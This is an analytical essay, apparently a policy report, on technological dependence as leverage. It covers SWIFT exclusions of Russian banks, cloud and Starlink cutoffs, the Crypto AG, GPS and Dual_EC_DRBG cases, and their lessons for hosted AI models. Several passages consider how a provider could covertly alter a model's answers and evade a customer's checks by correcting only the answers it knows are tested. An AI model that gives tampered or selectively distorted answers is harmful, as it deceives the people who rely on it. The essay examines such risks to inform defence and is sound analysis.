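After Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, the EU took five days to adopt a SWIFT ban, in consultation with the United States, Britain and Canada. Regulation 2022/345 of March 1 listed seven Russian banks, which SWIFT disconnected on March 12, according to Swift (2022). Three more followed on June 14, including Sberbank, the country's largest. Jiao and Wei calculate in *Financial Sanctions and Russian Trade* that the ten banks handled about a third of Russia's exports by value in 2016 and just under a quarter of its imports. Gazprombank, which received Europe's payments for gas, kept its connection because Europe was not ready to give up the gas.

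Drott, Goldbach and Nitsch (2024), in *The Effects of Sanctions on Russian Banks in TARGET2 Transactions Data*, compared the daily euro payments of sanctioned Russian banks with those of other Russian banks, before and after each measure. Exclusion from SWIFT reduced payments to and from the excluded banks by 99.9%. Payments had already fallen by about 99% after the ban was announced but before it took effect, because the banks' partners did not wait for it to start.

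Drott and colleagues conclude that exclusion from SWIFT had the largest effect of any financial sanction, but the margin over asset freezes is small. Their estimates imply that freezes alone cut payments by about 99%. By the end of 2022, nine of the ten banks disconnected from SWIFT were also under an EU asset freeze, including three whose assets were frozen before the SWIFT ban. The data cover only euro payments in one system, so they would not include money that moved through China's payment system.

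Trade fell much less than payments did. Jiao and Wei used records of individual Russian trade transactions to separate the effects of the SWIFT bans from those of Western banks' departure, which was mostly voluntary. The results held when they also accounted for trade sanctions.

| Measure | Russian imports from the West | Russian exports to the West |
|---|---|---|
| First SWIFT ban, March 2022 | −24.2% | −18.9% |
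| Second SWIFT ban, June 2022 | −36.7% | −17.3% |
| Departure of Western banks | −48.8% | −22.5% |

The departure of Western banks did more harm than either SWIFT ban, although governments generally had not required the banks to leave. The bans worked largely by driving companies out of foreign trade. The second ban cut the number of Russian importers by 13.3% and exporters by 8.15%, while companies that kept trading lost much less business.

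The bans had less effect outside the West. After the first ban, EU exports to Russia fell by 24% and US exports by 53.1%, but Chinese exports fell by only 4.59%. Jiao and Wei found that Russian companies got around the bans by settling trade in other currencies, mainly the Chinese renminbi, but found no significant role for barter.

Studies of total trade find even smaller effects. Using data through 2023, Yotov (2025) estimates that all the sanctions together had a relatively small average effect on trade between Russia and the countries imposing them, though the effects differed greatly among those countries. Russia's cost of trading with India, China and Turkey fell. According to the European Commission's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia* (2026), EU exports to Russia in 2025 were 66% below their 2021 level and imports were 83% below, but these declines also reflect the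 EU's own trade bans, so they don't isolate the effect of SWIFT exclusion.

In July 2025 the EU widened its SWIFT ban, which had covered only messaging, into a ban on any transaction with the listed banks. A year later, more than 100 Russian banks were subject to such bans. The original measure had evidently left gaps. It also did not achieve its political aim, as Russia was still fighting in Ukraine when the EU adopted its 21st sanctions package in July 2026.

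### The alternatives

In response to the American sanctions of 2018, France, Germany and Britain set up a company called INSTEX in 2019 to support trade with Iran. It was supposed to make cross-border payments unnecessary by having European importers of Iranian goods pay European exporters to Iran, with matching payments made inside Iran. Hardly anyone used it, and it closed in 2023. Macro Hive's *What Is the SWIFT Payment System?* takes the low use as evidence that companies avoid business outside SWIFT and outside American supervision even when it is legal.

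Russia's central bank created its own messaging network, SPFS, in 2014, the year campaigners first called for Russia to be cut off from SWIFT. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) thought SPFS could replace SWIFT within Russia in the medium term. Abroad it is much weaker, and its traffic is hard to measure because the central bank stopped naming the network's members in 2022. Russian exports stayed high after the bans, but an analysis of monthly data up to February 2024, published by interest.co.nz, attributes much of this to high oil prices.

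The EU is also working to keep SPFS small. In April 2026 it banned transactions with four banks in Kyrgyzstan, Laos and Azerbaijan for connecting to SPFS or otherwise helping Russia get around sanctions, according to EUbusiness's *EU adopts 20th package of sanctions against Russia*. In July it added another Kyrgyz bank with links to the network, according to the EEAS's *21st package of sanctions*. Clayton and colleagues expect a hegemon to protect its leverage in this way.

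China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System, or CIPS, is the most substantial of the three. It both carries payment messages and settles payments in renminbi. FXC Intelligence (2026) reports that CIPS handled an average of 674 billion renminbi ($99 billion) a day in May 2026, down from a record 920.5 billion in March, when the war in the Middle East raised demand for renminbi in the oil trade. It had 1,791 participating institutions at the end of March, but only 194 connected directly. CIPS processed roughly 36,000 transactions a day in March, while SWIFT carried some 18 million messages a day in 2016, although one payment can require several messages.

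CIPS also still uses SWIFT for messaging in a large proportion of its transactions, and less than 3% of payments through SWIFT are in renminbi, compared with 51% in dollars. CIPS has given Russia a partial way around the bans in its trade with China, but it has not given other countries a substitute for SWIFT.

Even a perfect messaging network would not end US leverage over foreign banks. In October 2026 the US Treasury warned foreign banks doing business with Iran that they could lose access to the American banking system without notice, according to Israel National News' *US Treasury warns foreign banks* (2026). A bank that loses this access can't make ordinary dollar payments, whichever network carries its messages.

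### How well the comparison with AI holds

Washington has more direct power over American AI providers than it ever had over SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative. For a dependent state, the 2018 suspension of Iranian banks is the more worrying precedent. European law forbade SWIFT to comply with US sanctions, but SWIFT cut off the banks anyway because it had too much to lose in the United States. The European board and staff of an American cloud company could one day face the same choice.

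Moving the data would also help less than it did in 2009. Once SWIFT kept its European messages in Europe, the United States had to negotiate for them. But under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can compel American companies to produce data they control, even when the servers are abroad. They may therefore still be able to obtain a ministry's requests to an American model in a Frankfurt data center. Those requests reveal far more than a payment message, which mostly shows who paid whom.

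AI is a weaker tool of exclusion than SWIFT because a ministry can change models on its own in days or months. Russia needed foreign banks to join SPFS, and could not persuade enough of them in the eight years between its launch and the 2022 bans. Advance notice would therefore help a ministry by giving it time to move to another provider, whereas it hurt the Russian banks by giving their partners time to abandon them.

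A cutoff is as visible with AI services as with SWIFT. The EU published the names of the banks and the dates, and SWIFT issued a customer guide with a section on the disconnection process. The surveillance stayed hidden until journalists revealed it, and no customer had detected it through testing.

SWIFT and American AI providers differ most in whether using them for pressure requires allied consent. EU sanctions require unanimity, which can come within days, as in 2022, or take weeks. The 21st package took six weeks to negotiate, according to Politis' *EU agrees 21st sanctions package against Russia* (2026). A threatened country can lobby any government whose agreement is needed. An American order to an American AI provider needs no foreign government's approval, so a dependent state would have to fight it in Washington or in American courts.

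There is no known case of SWIFT, or a government acting through it, secretly changing the content of a payment message. One reason may be that the sending and receiving banks both keep records and would soon notice that their accounts didn't match. In the closest case, in February 2016, thieves used Bangladesh Bank's own SWIFT credentials to send false payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and escaped with $81 million. They had planted software on Bangladesh Bank's computers to hide the confirmations, yet the bank discovered the theft within days. A ministry that asks a model to summarize a draft treaty has no matching record at another institution, so an omitted clause can go unnoticed unless someone reads the original or runs it through a second model.

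## Cloud and connectivity precedents: services withdrawn from customers abroad

A customer that loses its cloud provider can lose its email and records, whereas a bank excluded from SWIFT can't make payments through it but keeps its files. Between 2022 and 2025, a Dutch bank and an Indian oil refiner lost their cloud services. The prosecutor of an international court and an Israeli military unit lost narrower services, and Ukrainian troops lost satellite internet on part of the front. Sanctions led to the cutoffs of the bank, the refiner and the prosecutor. Microsoft and SpaceX seem to have made the other decisions on their own.

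### Amsterdam Trade Bank

Russia's Alfa-Bank owned 78% of Amsterdam Trade Bank (ATB), a small Dutch lender with 23,000 private account holders (Wessels, 2023, *Russia sanctions impacting insolvencies*). OFAC sanctioned Alfa-Bank on April 6, 2022, six weeks after the invasion of Ukraine. Such sanctions also bar Americans from dealing with any company in which the sanctioned party owns half or more, according to the law firm Willkie (2022). The restriction therefore applied to ATB, even though it had called itself an independent Dutch bank and publicly blamed Russia for the war.

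Microsoft shut down the bank's IT environment eight days before the bankruptcy, according to VBK's *Het recht van de curator op ongehinderde toegang tot digitale administratie*, a Dutch law firm's note on the case. Staff lost their email, and Amazon gave notice that it would withdraw its cloud storage. GTR's *Solvent but bankrupt* reports that the bank's accounts at Deutsche Bank, ING and UBS were also frozen and that an IT vendor ended its access to SEPA, the European payment system. A last attempt to sell the bank failed on the evening of April 21, and a court declared it bankrupt the next day, although it was solvent. Because the bank lost so many services at once, it is hard to say how much Microsoft's shutdown contributed to its collapse.

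Microsoft could probably have waited. The trustees who took over the bank argued that Microsoft had a month to wind down the service, the Dutch trade paper Computable reported. OFAC's *General License No. 23* supports their argument. It allowed companies to wind down their dealings with Alfa-Bank and its majority-owned businesses until May 6, but did not require them to use that time.

The trustees then needed the bank's records to pay creditors and find buyers for its loans. Microsoft refused to release them, even after the trustees set up a separate foundation to take over the bank's business. It told the court that it should not have to risk criminal and financial penalties, that the foundation was a blatant attempt to get around the sanctions, and that the trustees should ask the authorities for an exemption. The trustees' lawyer said getting one would take at least six months. Amazon,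 facing the same sanctions, agreed to hand over 44 terabytes of data.

On May 3 an Amsterdam judge gave Microsoft 48 hours to restore access, with a penalty of €10 million a day, up to €100 million, if it failed. The judge saw no significant legal risk to Microsoft and accused it of being evasive about which of its subsidiaries the trustees had to sue. Two days later OFAC's *General License No. 32* (2022) authorized winding down business with ATB until July 12, which suggests that the US government did not object to an orderly liquidation.

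### The prosecutor of the International Criminal Court

In February 2025 President Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The sanctions barred American companies from providing Khan with services. That May, the Associated Press, citing ICC staff, reported that Microsoft had canceled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service (Quell, 2025, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*).

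Microsoft (2025) gave a different account in a statement to Danish media, saying it had been in touch with the court since February, throughout the process that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official", and had never suspended its services to the ICC. The statement does not specify who disconnected Khan. It is compatible with the staff's account, because a company can close one person's account and keep serving the organization.

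Microsoft executive Hugh Milward was more definite before a British parliamentary committee in February 2026. He said that the ICC had decided to end the service, according to the transcript (Business and Trade Committee, *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU*, 2026). When an MP objected that Microsoft had been forced to follow the sanctions, Milward answered "We did" and added that the court could switch its own users on and off. Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that Microsoft later apologized to the committee and asked it to correct the record. Microsoft went back to saying that it had been in contact with the court throughout.

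The sanctions were probably the reason Khan's account was closed, whether Microsoft or the court closed it. Microsoft risked penalties if it kept serving him, and the court had an interest in protecting the rest of its contract. Microsoft has since changed its policy, and the Ukrainian site Mezha reported that four of the court's judges kept their accounts after Washington sanctioned them. Even so, the court was moving away from Microsoft by the end of October 2025. The University of Reading's *ICC's Microsoft break is significant break from US tech* (2025) discusses the move.

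In June 2025 a member of the British Parliament asked what the dispute meant for the government's own use of Microsoft products, on which it depended heavily. Parallel Parliament's *Microsoft* (2025) reproduces the answer, in which ministers relied on the company's word. They understood that Microsoft had strongly denied blocking the account, so they said it would be inappropriate to comment.

### Nayara Energy

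Governments other than the United States can also cut off distant customers through sanctions. On July 18, 2025, the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, which runs India's third-biggest refinery and is 49.13% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. Within ten days, Microsoft, an American company, had suspended its services to Nayara in India.

The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reports that Nayara called the suspension abrupt and complained that it could not reach its own data despite "fully paid-up licences". Employees lost their official email and switched to Rediff, an Indian provider. The refinery also had to cut operations, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts, both of which followed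 from the sanctions themselves.

On July 28 Nayara asked the Delhi High Court to order Microsoft to resume service under their contract. It argued that EU sanctions were not binding in India or the United States, according to Dhanam's *Delhi HC notice to Microsoft over suspension of services*. Service resumed two days later. The judge's order, *Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation India Pvt Ltd & Anr* (2025), did not rule on the merits and left all the parties' arguments open, although Nayara announced that the court had closed the case in its favor, as WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025) reported. Microsoft said only that it was talking with the EU about continuing service.

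The German software company SAP read the same sanctions more strictly. On July 24 it stopped supporting the programs Nayara had already installed, so Nayara lost access to updates, expert help and the license keys it needed for new hardware. SAP's Indian subsidiary told the Delhi court that it could face criminal penalties in Germany if it continued the support. It also cited a contract clause that freed SAP from liability when export laws prevented it from providing support. SAP had not yet filed a reply when Bansal (2025), in *Nayara Energy Limited vs Sap India Private Limited & Anr*, declined to order it to resume support. The case was still before the court in 2026, according to Rediff's *Nayara vs SAP*.

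SAP had less choice than Microsoft because SAP's parent company is European. Microsoft may also have been constrained, because the EU regulation covers any company incorporated in a member state. In the ATB case, the judge directed the order at Microsoft's Irish subsidiary. If that subsidiary also helped serve Nayara, Microsoft had more reason to worry about the regulation than Nayara acknowledged.

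### An Israeli military unit and Starlink in Ukraine

In August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft announced a review nine days later. It then disabled some of the Israeli defense ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company's terms of service prohibit such surveillance. He cited no sanctions or government order, and said Microsoft's work protecting Israel's cybersecurity would continue.

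Microsoft said it had not looked at the ministry's data. It relied on its own business records, which included evidence of the ministry's storage use in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources knew things the company could not find out under its privacy commitments. A provider that keeps such commitments may therefore know little about what a customer is doing but still be able to withdraw AI services from only one part of a foreign state.

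Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that around September 30, 2022, Elon Musk told a SpaceX engineer to cut Starlink coverage in areas Ukraine was trying to retake, including Kherson (reprinted in the Asian Age as *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory*, 2025). According to the report, staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals, drones watching Russian forces went dark, and artillery units had trouble aiming. A Ukrainian military official said that an attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav failed as a result. Ukraine later took the town.

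SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate but did not identify any errors. A few months earlier, Musk had written, "We would never do such a thing." The three sources believed that Musk feared Russia would answer Ukrainian advances with nuclear weapons. How long the outage lasted is unknown. The US government apparently had little to do with the decision. Fortune (2023) reported that Musk was getting no US funding for the service when Ukraine made a request for it in 2022, and senators later asked the Pentagon why Musk, rather than an American official, was deciding when Ukraine could use the network.

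The Kherson shutdown is separate from a better-known story about Crimea. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, wrote that Musk had ordered coverage switched off there to stop an attack on Russian ships. Musk replied that Crimea had never had coverage and that he had refused a request to provide it, and Isaacson conceded that his account was flawed. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, did say in February 2023 that the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink for offensive purposes such as drone attacks. This was conditioning, since the service depended on how the customer used it.

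Troops near Kherson lost their connection completely and could not tell whether the cause was a technical fault, Russian sabotage or something else. Ukrainian officials called the Pentagon but learned little.

### How caution produces a cutoff

| Case | Who decided, and on what basis | Warning | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam Trade Bank | Microsoft, citing US and EU sanctions | At most eight days after the US sanctions | About three weeks | A court ordered access, after the bank had failed |
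| ICC prosecutor | Microsoft or the court (disputed), because of US sanctions | Talks from February | Unclear | Khan changed providers; the court began to leave Microsoft |
| Nayara Energy | Microsoft, because of EU sanctions | None, by Nayara's account | Less than two weeks | Microsoft restored service during the lawsuit |
| Israeli military unit | Microsoft, under its terms of service | A public review | Open-ended | The ministry lost selected services |
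| Starlink near Kherson | Musk, according to Reuters; SpaceX disputes the report | None | Unknown | Starlink continues to serve Ukraine |

Khan's case comes closest to a government order, because the sanctions named him and prohibited American companies from serving him. The US government banned business with ATB but gave companies time to withdraw, and Microsoft chose to leave early. Doing more than sanctions require is called overcompliance. Microsoft may also have overcomplied in Nayara's case, since it restored the service while the sanctions were still in force, but SAP's reading of the same rules makes this less certain.

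Suppose a cloud company makes $200,000 a year in profit from a foreign bank and could face a $50 million penalty for breaking sanctions. If its lawyers put the chance of a penalty above 0.4%, the expected penalty exceeds a year's profit from the bank. Leaving too early usually costs the company only that profit and perhaps a lawsuit, so it has an incentive to leave. The Amsterdam judge changed this calculation by making refusal cost €10 million a day. VBK's note raises the possibility that Microsoft waited for a court order so that it could justify itself to the sanctions authorities.

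Governments can't easily reverse this caution. In April 2022 OFAC tried to clarify that a Ukrainian bank with the Alfa-Bank name was not under sanctions. The law firm ArentFox Schiff (2022) expected other banks to still reject or delay most international transfers that mentioned it, and thought OFAC could do little about it.

Overcompliance can help a government that wants leverage, because the cutoff may be harsher than it asked for and it can truthfully deny having ordered it. But the government also loses some control over the result. ATB's collapse hurt 93 employees in the Netherlands and, in the view of the Dutch sanctions lawyer Sebastiaan Bennink, would hardly trouble the Russian government. And if frightened companies stay away after a government has withdrawn its threat, the target gains little by giving in. An AI provider would have the same reasons for caution, and a ministry it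 cut off might have no one to negotiate with except the provider's lawyers.

### What the providers have promised

In April 2025, as transatlantic relations worsened, Microsoft president Brad Smith went to Brussels to reassure European customers. He announced more data centers in 16 European countries and partnerships with European cloud companies, Fortune (2025) reported. Microsoft also promised to resist any US order to shut down its cloud operations in Europe, which it called "exceedingly unlikely", according to Columbia Journalism Review. European fears of a shutdown are evidence of lost trust, but none of the cases above involved an American order to close a European government's cloud.

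Milward told the British committee that Microsoft would defend its government customers in US courts "all the way to the extreme end", and that its contracts included commitments to support customers. A court challenge could delay or defeat an order, but Techzine points out that Microsoft would have to comply if it lost. Contracts also offer limited protection, especially if they contain a clause like SAP's. Microsoft's statement about Khan shows that a company can keep a promise to serve an organization while one of the organization's officials loses access.

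Local data centers offer even less protection against a US order. Liam Byrne, who chaired the session, asked what would stop the White House from suspending cloud services the way it now imposes tariffs. Milward had already said that data was no safer for being on British soil, and he mainly argued that the United States would be foolish to damage one of its largest exports. Microsoft has also created a new governance structure in the EU and offered to include Britain. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud goes further, but Froman calls such arrangements only "quasi-sovereign", and the US government could still threaten the parent company.

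Customers can also encrypt their data with their own keys, which makes it harder for a provider to read stored files but does not oblige it to keep the service running. Microsoft's strongest protection against a sudden cutoff is Azure Local, a version of its cloud that can run disconnected in the customer's own country. An American order could still stop updates and support, but it would not immediately shut down work already running there. Milward said Azure Local could run disconnected "over a period of time for certain types of workload", but did not tell the committee how long.

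## Precedents for secretly or selectively weakened technology

The customers in the cloud cases knew, sooner or later, that they had lost a service. But the cipher machines that governments bought from the Swiss company Crypto AG seemed to work perfectly while American and West German intelligence read many of the messages. In two other cases, a weakened product also kept working. The US government openly made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until May 2000, and Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that was part of a US encryption standard, probably contains a back door.

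### Crypto AG

Boris Hagelin, a Swedish engineer who had made a fortune from a cipher machine for the US Army, opened Crypto AG in 1952. By then he had begun to work out an informal understanding with William Friedman, a leading American codebreaker, about which countries could have his best machines. In a December 1957 memo published by the National Security Archive (2020), Friedman described a planned line of machines with different levels of security. "West-oriented countries" would get stronger encryption than friendly neutrals (perhaps including Finland) or countries of doubtful loyalty (such as India, Egypt and Indonesia). Secret marks on the instructions would show insiders which level a customer had.

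Instructions mattered because a customer could set up the same mechanical cipher machine securely or insecurely. According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications, agreed in 1963 to rewrite the manuals so that different customers would get different ideas of how to operate the machines securely. This account draws on leaked CIA and German histories.

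Electronic machines let the agencies build the weakness in. Such a machine combines a message with a long stream of bits that should look random to anyone without the key. Peter Jenks of the NSA found a way to generate a stream that looked random but could be predicted by the agency with enough computing power. One rigged voice encryptor hid its key in the start of each transmission. The other rigged machines did not reveal their keys, but they were easier to break for someone who knew how they worked.

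In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought the company for 25 million Swiss francs. Each took half, and a Liechtenstein law firm helped hide their ownership, which most employees never knew about. The BND sold its share to the CIA in 1994, and the operation ended in 2018, when the company was broken up.

Daily Sabah (2020) puts the number of client states at some 120, Kornbluh's *The CIA rigged foreign spy devices for years* (2020) at more than 100, and Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring's *Operation Rubicon* at over 60. These estimates may differ partly because some count customers and others count targets. Crypto Museum, for example, lists 62 states and the United Nations as targets, and considers its list incomplete.

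The partners first agreed to let all NATO members, Sweden and Switzerland buy secure machines. The NSA then kept removing allies from the list, including Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey, while the BND objected to selling weak machines to its own allies. By 1977 the NSA could read about 57% of the enciphered messages it intercepted, compared with an estimated 29% or less without Crypto AG.

### The customers who complained

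Several governments found flaws within a few years. Austria and Yugoslavia had found one by 1974 in a machine whose algorithm came from the German cipher office. Italy and Egypt found another by 1976 and demanded an explanation. The company took their machines back and installed a different improved algorithm for each customer. The new algorithms were harder to break, but the NSA could still break them.

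One repair went too far for the owners. When the Syrian army found a weakness in its voice encryptor, Peter Frutiger, the company's head of research, replaced the algorithm with a secure one, and the NSA lost its access to Syrian traffic. The company fired him in March 1977. (In 2020 Frutiger said that he had knowingly worked with the agencies and had left for reasons of conscience.)

In 1979 another engineer, Jürg Spörndli, showed that about 100 characters of known text were enough to break the company's main product line, which had sold more than 1,700 machines. The Argentine navy found the same weakness that June and accepted a fix designed by the NSA. After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina learned that the Americans and British had been reading its messages. Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematician whom the agencies had placed in the company, flew to Buenos Aires and blamed an old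 voice scrambler, and Argentina kept buying from the company.

Egypt changed suppliers, but the BND controlled its new one, the Austrian company Mils Electronic, at the time too. Crypto Museum names more than a dozen other manufacturers that Western intelligence services influenced or owned.

Some customers became suspicious because of what American officials seemed to know. In 1986 President Reagan announced that he had direct and irrefutable evidence of Libya's part in the bombing of a Berlin discotheque. Der Spiegel (1996) inferred that American services had read radio messages between Tripoli and its embassy in East Berlin. After the bombing, Iran questioned Hans Bühler, Crypto AG's top salesman, about the machines but kept using them. In 1988 the NSA decrypted 19,000 Iranian messages, 80–90% of the country's total.

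### From suspicion to proof

In 1977 Crypto AG's former head of research told the Swiss federal police that foreign intelligence services owned the company and had it weaken machines meant for export. According to GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of a Swiss parliamentary inquiry, technical experts at a government signals office advised the police to obtain a suspect machine from abroad, which took until 1982. A year later the experts concluded that they could neither prove nor rule out tampering, although the circuits did not quite match the user manual.

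Iran arrested Bühler in March 1992 and held him for nine months on charges that included spying. He knew nothing about the company's owners, and the CIA believed that Iran wanted to trade him for an Iranian held in Switzerland. The BND secretly paid his bail of $1 million. The company fired him soon after his return, and he began telling journalists that its machines had back doors.

The police opened another inquiry in 1994 and questioned Bühler and 20 other people connected with the company. Only two of them could report any alleged tampering, and the police never identified the company's owners. Swiss foreign intelligence had known since the autumn of 1993 who the owners were and that the company exported weak machines. But it told the police that it had no sign of foreign services behind the company. It was also working on breaking the weak machines' encryption itself.

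In December 1995 the *Baltimore Sun* described minutes showing an NSA cryptographer at a 1975 meeting with the designers of a Crypto AG machine. The company's chief executive dismissed the reports as "pure invention", and the company stayed in business for another two decades. Proof came in February 2020, when the German broadcaster ZDF, *The Washington Post* and Swiss television published their findings from a leaked CIA history of nearly 100 pages. The Swiss parliament's oversight delegation, GPDel, obtained the same history from Swiss intelligence and had no doubt that it was authentic, though the delegation found mistakes about Switzerland.

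The theory of hidden interference holds that the risk of discovery grows with the number of insiders. The Crypto AG case shows that discovery can have little effect for a long time. Engineers, salesmen, customers and reporters all found part of the truth, and each time the company offered a harmless explanation and usually a repair. Many customers lacked the experts to reject the explanation.

Switzerland's own machines were probably secure, partly because, according to GPDel, the authorities could inspect the equipment and even influence its design. GPDel thinks this is possible only with suppliers that develop and build their products in the country. Few states could demand the same of an AI provider.

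### GPS Selective Availability

Under a policy called Selective Availability, the US military deliberately introduced timing errors into the civilian GPS signal and gave its own forces the means to remove them. A GPS receiver calculates its distance from several satellites by measuring how long their signals take to arrive. Radio waves travel about 30 centimeters in a billionth of a second, so a timing error of 100 billionths of a second changes the calculated distance by about 30 meters. The policy was meant to keep hostile forces from using precise positions, and the US government's page on *Selective Availability* gives national security as the reason for it.

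The United States stopped deliberately degrading civilian GPS signals at midnight on May 1, 2000. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, promised civilians up to ten times better accuracy. According to StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2000), civilian receivers had been accurate to within 100 meters, and would now be accurate to within 12 meters in over 95% of readings and within 6 meters in about half.

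By then, many users could already get around the degradation with differential correction. A station at a precisely surveyed point compares its known position with the signals it receives, calculates the errors, and broadcasts corrections. Nearby receivers are subject to almost the same errors, so they can apply these corrections. The US Coast Guard ran such a service for ships, removing errors that another part of the government had introduced. Russia's satellite system, GLONASS, gave civilians a second signal without deliberate errors, though Russia had let much of the system decay. The European Union was planning a third system, Galileo.

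These alternatives made Selective Availability less useful, but it is hard to say how much they influenced the decision to end it. The White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) presents the decision as a benefit to civilian and commercial users. This Day in Tech History's *GPS Gets Less Selective* reports that the errors were due to end in 2006, but Clinton could stop them early because the armed forces had learned to deny GPS to an enemy in one area without affecting the rest of the world. If so, the United States ended the worldwide errors because it could now restrict GPS selectively.

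India's experience in 1999 is often cited as a case of selective denial. Indian press accounts have long said that the United States refused India GPS data during the Kargil conflict with Pakistan, and that this led India to build its own navigation system. The story is plausible but poorly documented, and the usual versions do not make clear what India requested. GPS satellites broadcast to everyone, so Indian troops could use the ordinary signal without permission, with the same errors as other civilian users. Washington could have refused access to the encrypted military signal or to some other precise data. Such a refusal would have denied something extra to a country at war, but it would not show that the United States had worsened India's existing service.

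After 2000 the US government could still have turned the errors back on, and StrategyPage expected it to do so in wartime. In September 2007 the government announced that it would buy its next generation of satellites, GPS III, without the feature. This was a stronger commitment than a promise, because a later president could not easily add the feature to satellites already in orbit. An AI provider has no obvious way to make a similar commitment, since it can write a new system prompt in minutes.

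### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption software needs random numbers to make its keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can often work out the keys. The NSA developed a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG in the early 2000s, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included it in a 2006 standard with three other generators. The security company RSA had already made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in a widely used software toolkit in 2004, according to Niederhagen's *Dual EC*.

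Researchers became suspicious almost at once. In early 2006 they found a small bias in the generator's output, which made some numbers more likely than others. In *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, Schneier considered the bias a cause for concern, though too small to make the generator unusable. The generator was also about a thousand times slower than the alternatives, according to Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013), so it was odd that anyone wanted it in the standard.

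In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed a cryptography conference how a back door could work. The standard fixes two points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object whose points can be added together. The generator keeps a secret number s. At each step it does the following, where x(·) means a point's horizontal coordinate:

new s = x(s·P)

output = x(new s·Q), with the first 16 bits removed

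Suppose an attacker chose the points and knows a number d for which P = d·Q. After seeing one output, the attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, one of which gives the point (new s)·Q. Multiplying that point by d gives (new s)·P, whose horizontal coordinate is the generator's next secret number. The attacker needs a little more output to rule out the wrong guesses, and can then predict everything the generator produces.

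Nobody can practically calculate d from P and Q alone, but whoever selects the points can choose d first. So Shumow and Ferguson could prove that the design allowed a back door, but not that anyone had kept d.

The evidence about intent came in September 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden. According to an archived encyclopedia article, *Dual EC DRBG*, *The New York Times* reported, citing internal memos, that the NSA had eventually become the standard's sole editor. NIST recommended against using the generator that month, but insisted that it would never deliberately weaken a standard. Cryptography Engineering's *The strange story of “Extended Random”* describes the back door as effectively confirmed, but notes that absolute proof is rare because a stupid mistake could usually explain the same evidence. Project Bullrun, a site run by researchers who studied the generator, says only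 that the news reports "appeared to confirm" the back door.

### How long the secrets lasted

| Case | Start | First sign of a flaw | Evidence of intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | 1970, joint purchase | By 1974, from customers' own analysis | 2020, from a leaked CIA history, 50 years after the purchase |
| GPS | Public policy | Immediate | The government's own announcement |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | 2006, NIST standard | 2006–07, from outside researchers | 2013, from leaked NSA memos, 7 years after publication |

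In both secret cases, technical analysis found the weakness within about four years, but evidence of who had wanted it came only from leaked documents. Insiders had accused Crypto AG's owners decades earlier but could not prove their claims without documents. Dual_EC_DRBG probably aroused suspicion faster because NIST published the design for anyone to study, while Crypto AG's customers worked separately and had reasons to keep quiet. Argentina, for example, wanted the company to promise not to tell neighboring countries about the flaw, so that Argentina could read their messages. These detection times may be shorter than is typical, because the table can't include operations that nobody has exposed.

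None of the three was coercion, because nobody attached a demand to the weakening.

### Why a hosted model is harder to check

A cipher machine normally produces the same output for the same message and settings, and a GPS receiver's reading at a surveyed point can be checked against the known position. A hosted model often gives different answers to the same question even when the model hasn't changed, and several different summaries of a treaty may all be acceptable. One odd answer therefore proves very little, and a customer needs many answers and a statistical test to distinguish a change in the model from chance.

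Legitimate updates also make a dishonest one easier to hide. When the NSA wanted to replace the algorithm in one of Crypto AG's portable machines, a skilled engineer had to solder in three new chips. An AI provider can make an equivalent change for every customer overnight, among its routine updates. It can also respond to a complaint as Crypto AG did, by correcting only the answers that the customer is known to check.

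An altered model is in one respect easier to detect than the rigged cipher machines. Those machines delivered every message intact, so a customer could not discover the weakness by reading its own messages. A provider that wants to mislead a ministry has to distort the text it sends back, which gives the ministry some chance of noticing.

Suspected tampering is harder to prove later in an AI model than in a cipher machine. Swiss experts waited three years for a suspect cipher machine but could still take it apart when it arrived. A ministry that doubts an answer a model gave it in April can't examine the same model in July unless the provider has kept a copy and is willing to share it.

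## The 2026 US order that took two Anthropic models offline

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a license. Anthropic shut both models down worldwide and told its customers the same evening that the government had forced it to do so. By comparison, proof of the Crypto AG operation took 50 years to emerge. Fable 5 came back on July 1 with a new filter that blocked some requests the model had previously answered. The order plainly denied users service, and it may also be a case where a government changed a model's behavior for users abroad.

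### From launch to shutdown

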